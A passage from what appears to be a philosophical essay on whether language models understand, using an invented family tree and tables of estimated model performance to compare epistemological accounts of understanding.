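However, some requirements for understanding a subject come from the subject itself, so it isn't anthropocentric to impose them. If Ada is Daphne's mother, then Daphne is Ada's child, and anyone who fails to see this has not understood what a mother is. We would expect a Martian who understands families to see this too, just as we would expect one who understands chemistry to see how a change in temperature would affect a reaction.

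The requirements to combine facts and to revise the consequences of a change follow from the way the parts of a subject depend on each other, but the requirements to answer instantly or use a single mechanism do not. Reversal falls partly in each group, because seeing that a relation has an inverse is part of grasping the relation, while recalling a rare name from a description is largely a matter of memory. Stability under rewording also depends partly on knowledge of the language, since someone can understand chemistry and still misread an unusual question about it.

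Human assumptions can also lead researchers to overestimate what a model understands. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature or circuit that plays no significant part in what a network does, and may mistake it for a familiar concept. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the preeclampsia example, because suppressing the feature changed the answer.

### A family tree

A family tree is a useful test case because its relations have clear inverses and the facts depend on each other. The dependence need not be causal. For example, Ada becomes a grandmother when her daughter has a child.

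Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Leo's mother is Daphne, that Daphne's mother is Ada, and that Daphne's sister is Ines, along with many similar facts about an invented family. Each fact appears in many wordings, but the two names always come in the same order. The table gives estimates of how well a large current model would do, based on experiments with other invented facts.

| Condition | Example | Weights alone | With written reasoning | With the facts in the prompt |
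|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | Who is the mother of Leo's mother? | Mostly fails | Mostly passes | Passes |
| Revision | If Leo's mother were Ines, who would be his aunt? | Partly passes | Partly passes | Mostly passes |
| Reversal | Who is Daphne's child? | Fails | Sometimes passes | Passes |
| Stability | Which woman is Leo the son of? | Partly passes | Does somewhat better | Probably passes |
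| Structured representation | Does one stored link serve all these questions? | Probably not | No change to the weights | Does not depend on stored links |

How fully the model revises its knowledge also depends on how it learns about the change. After an edit to its weights, it would probably still name Daphne as Leo's mother in some answers. Training on many documents about the new family would carry the change into more of its answers. In either case, the model should still name Ada as Leo's grandmother, because she is the mother of both Daphne and Ines.

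The model may do badly on this family and still grasp family relationships in general, like Zhu and colleagues' small models, which had learned that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". On Beckmann and Queloz's three levels, such a model has the concepts and at least one principle but a poor grasp of the particular facts.

The next table gives a judgement on each account of understanding for the invented family as a whole. A defender of any of the accounts might dispute some of these judgements.

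| Account | Weights alone | With written reasoning | With the facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig: grasping the links in a body of information | Failed | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Grimm: anticipating the effects of a change | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Kelp: knowledge whose parts rest on each other | Failed | Partly met | Partly met |
| Dellsén: an accurate model of what depends on what | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
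| Elgin: a usable network of commitments that responds to evidence | Failed | Partly met | Partly met |
| Freeborn: an internal model that captures regularities and predicts reliably | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met |
| Queloz and Beckmann: sound circuitry in control of the output | Met for some questions | Met for more questions | Met for most questions |

The weights do not meet Kelp's standard because "Ada is Leo's grandmother" should be based on the facts about Leo and Daphne, and the model cannot reliably bring those facts together. They partly meet Grimm's and Dellsén's standards because the model has general knowledge of how family relationships depend on one another, even if it cannot apply that knowledge to everyone in the family. Even with all the facts in the prompt, the model only partly meets Kelp's and Elgin's standards. It is unclear whether it has beliefs that could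 amount to knowledge, as Kelp requires, or endorses anything on reflection, as Elgin requires.

The weights would give better results for a well-known family, such as the British royal family, because many texts describe its members' relationships in both directions and in combination. They would probably also give better results for basic chemistry. Textbooks explain its main connections in many ways, and regularities such as those in the periodic table cover many facts, so the subject meets Freeborn's condition that there be something simple to discover.

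The more often textbooks explain a connection, the harder it is to tell whether a model has understood it or memorised the explanation. Researchers could test this by asking the model what would happen if the laws of chemistry were slightly different, for example if chlorine attracted electrons much less strongly. They could then check whether its answers about salt, bleach and hydrochloric acid all changed consistently.
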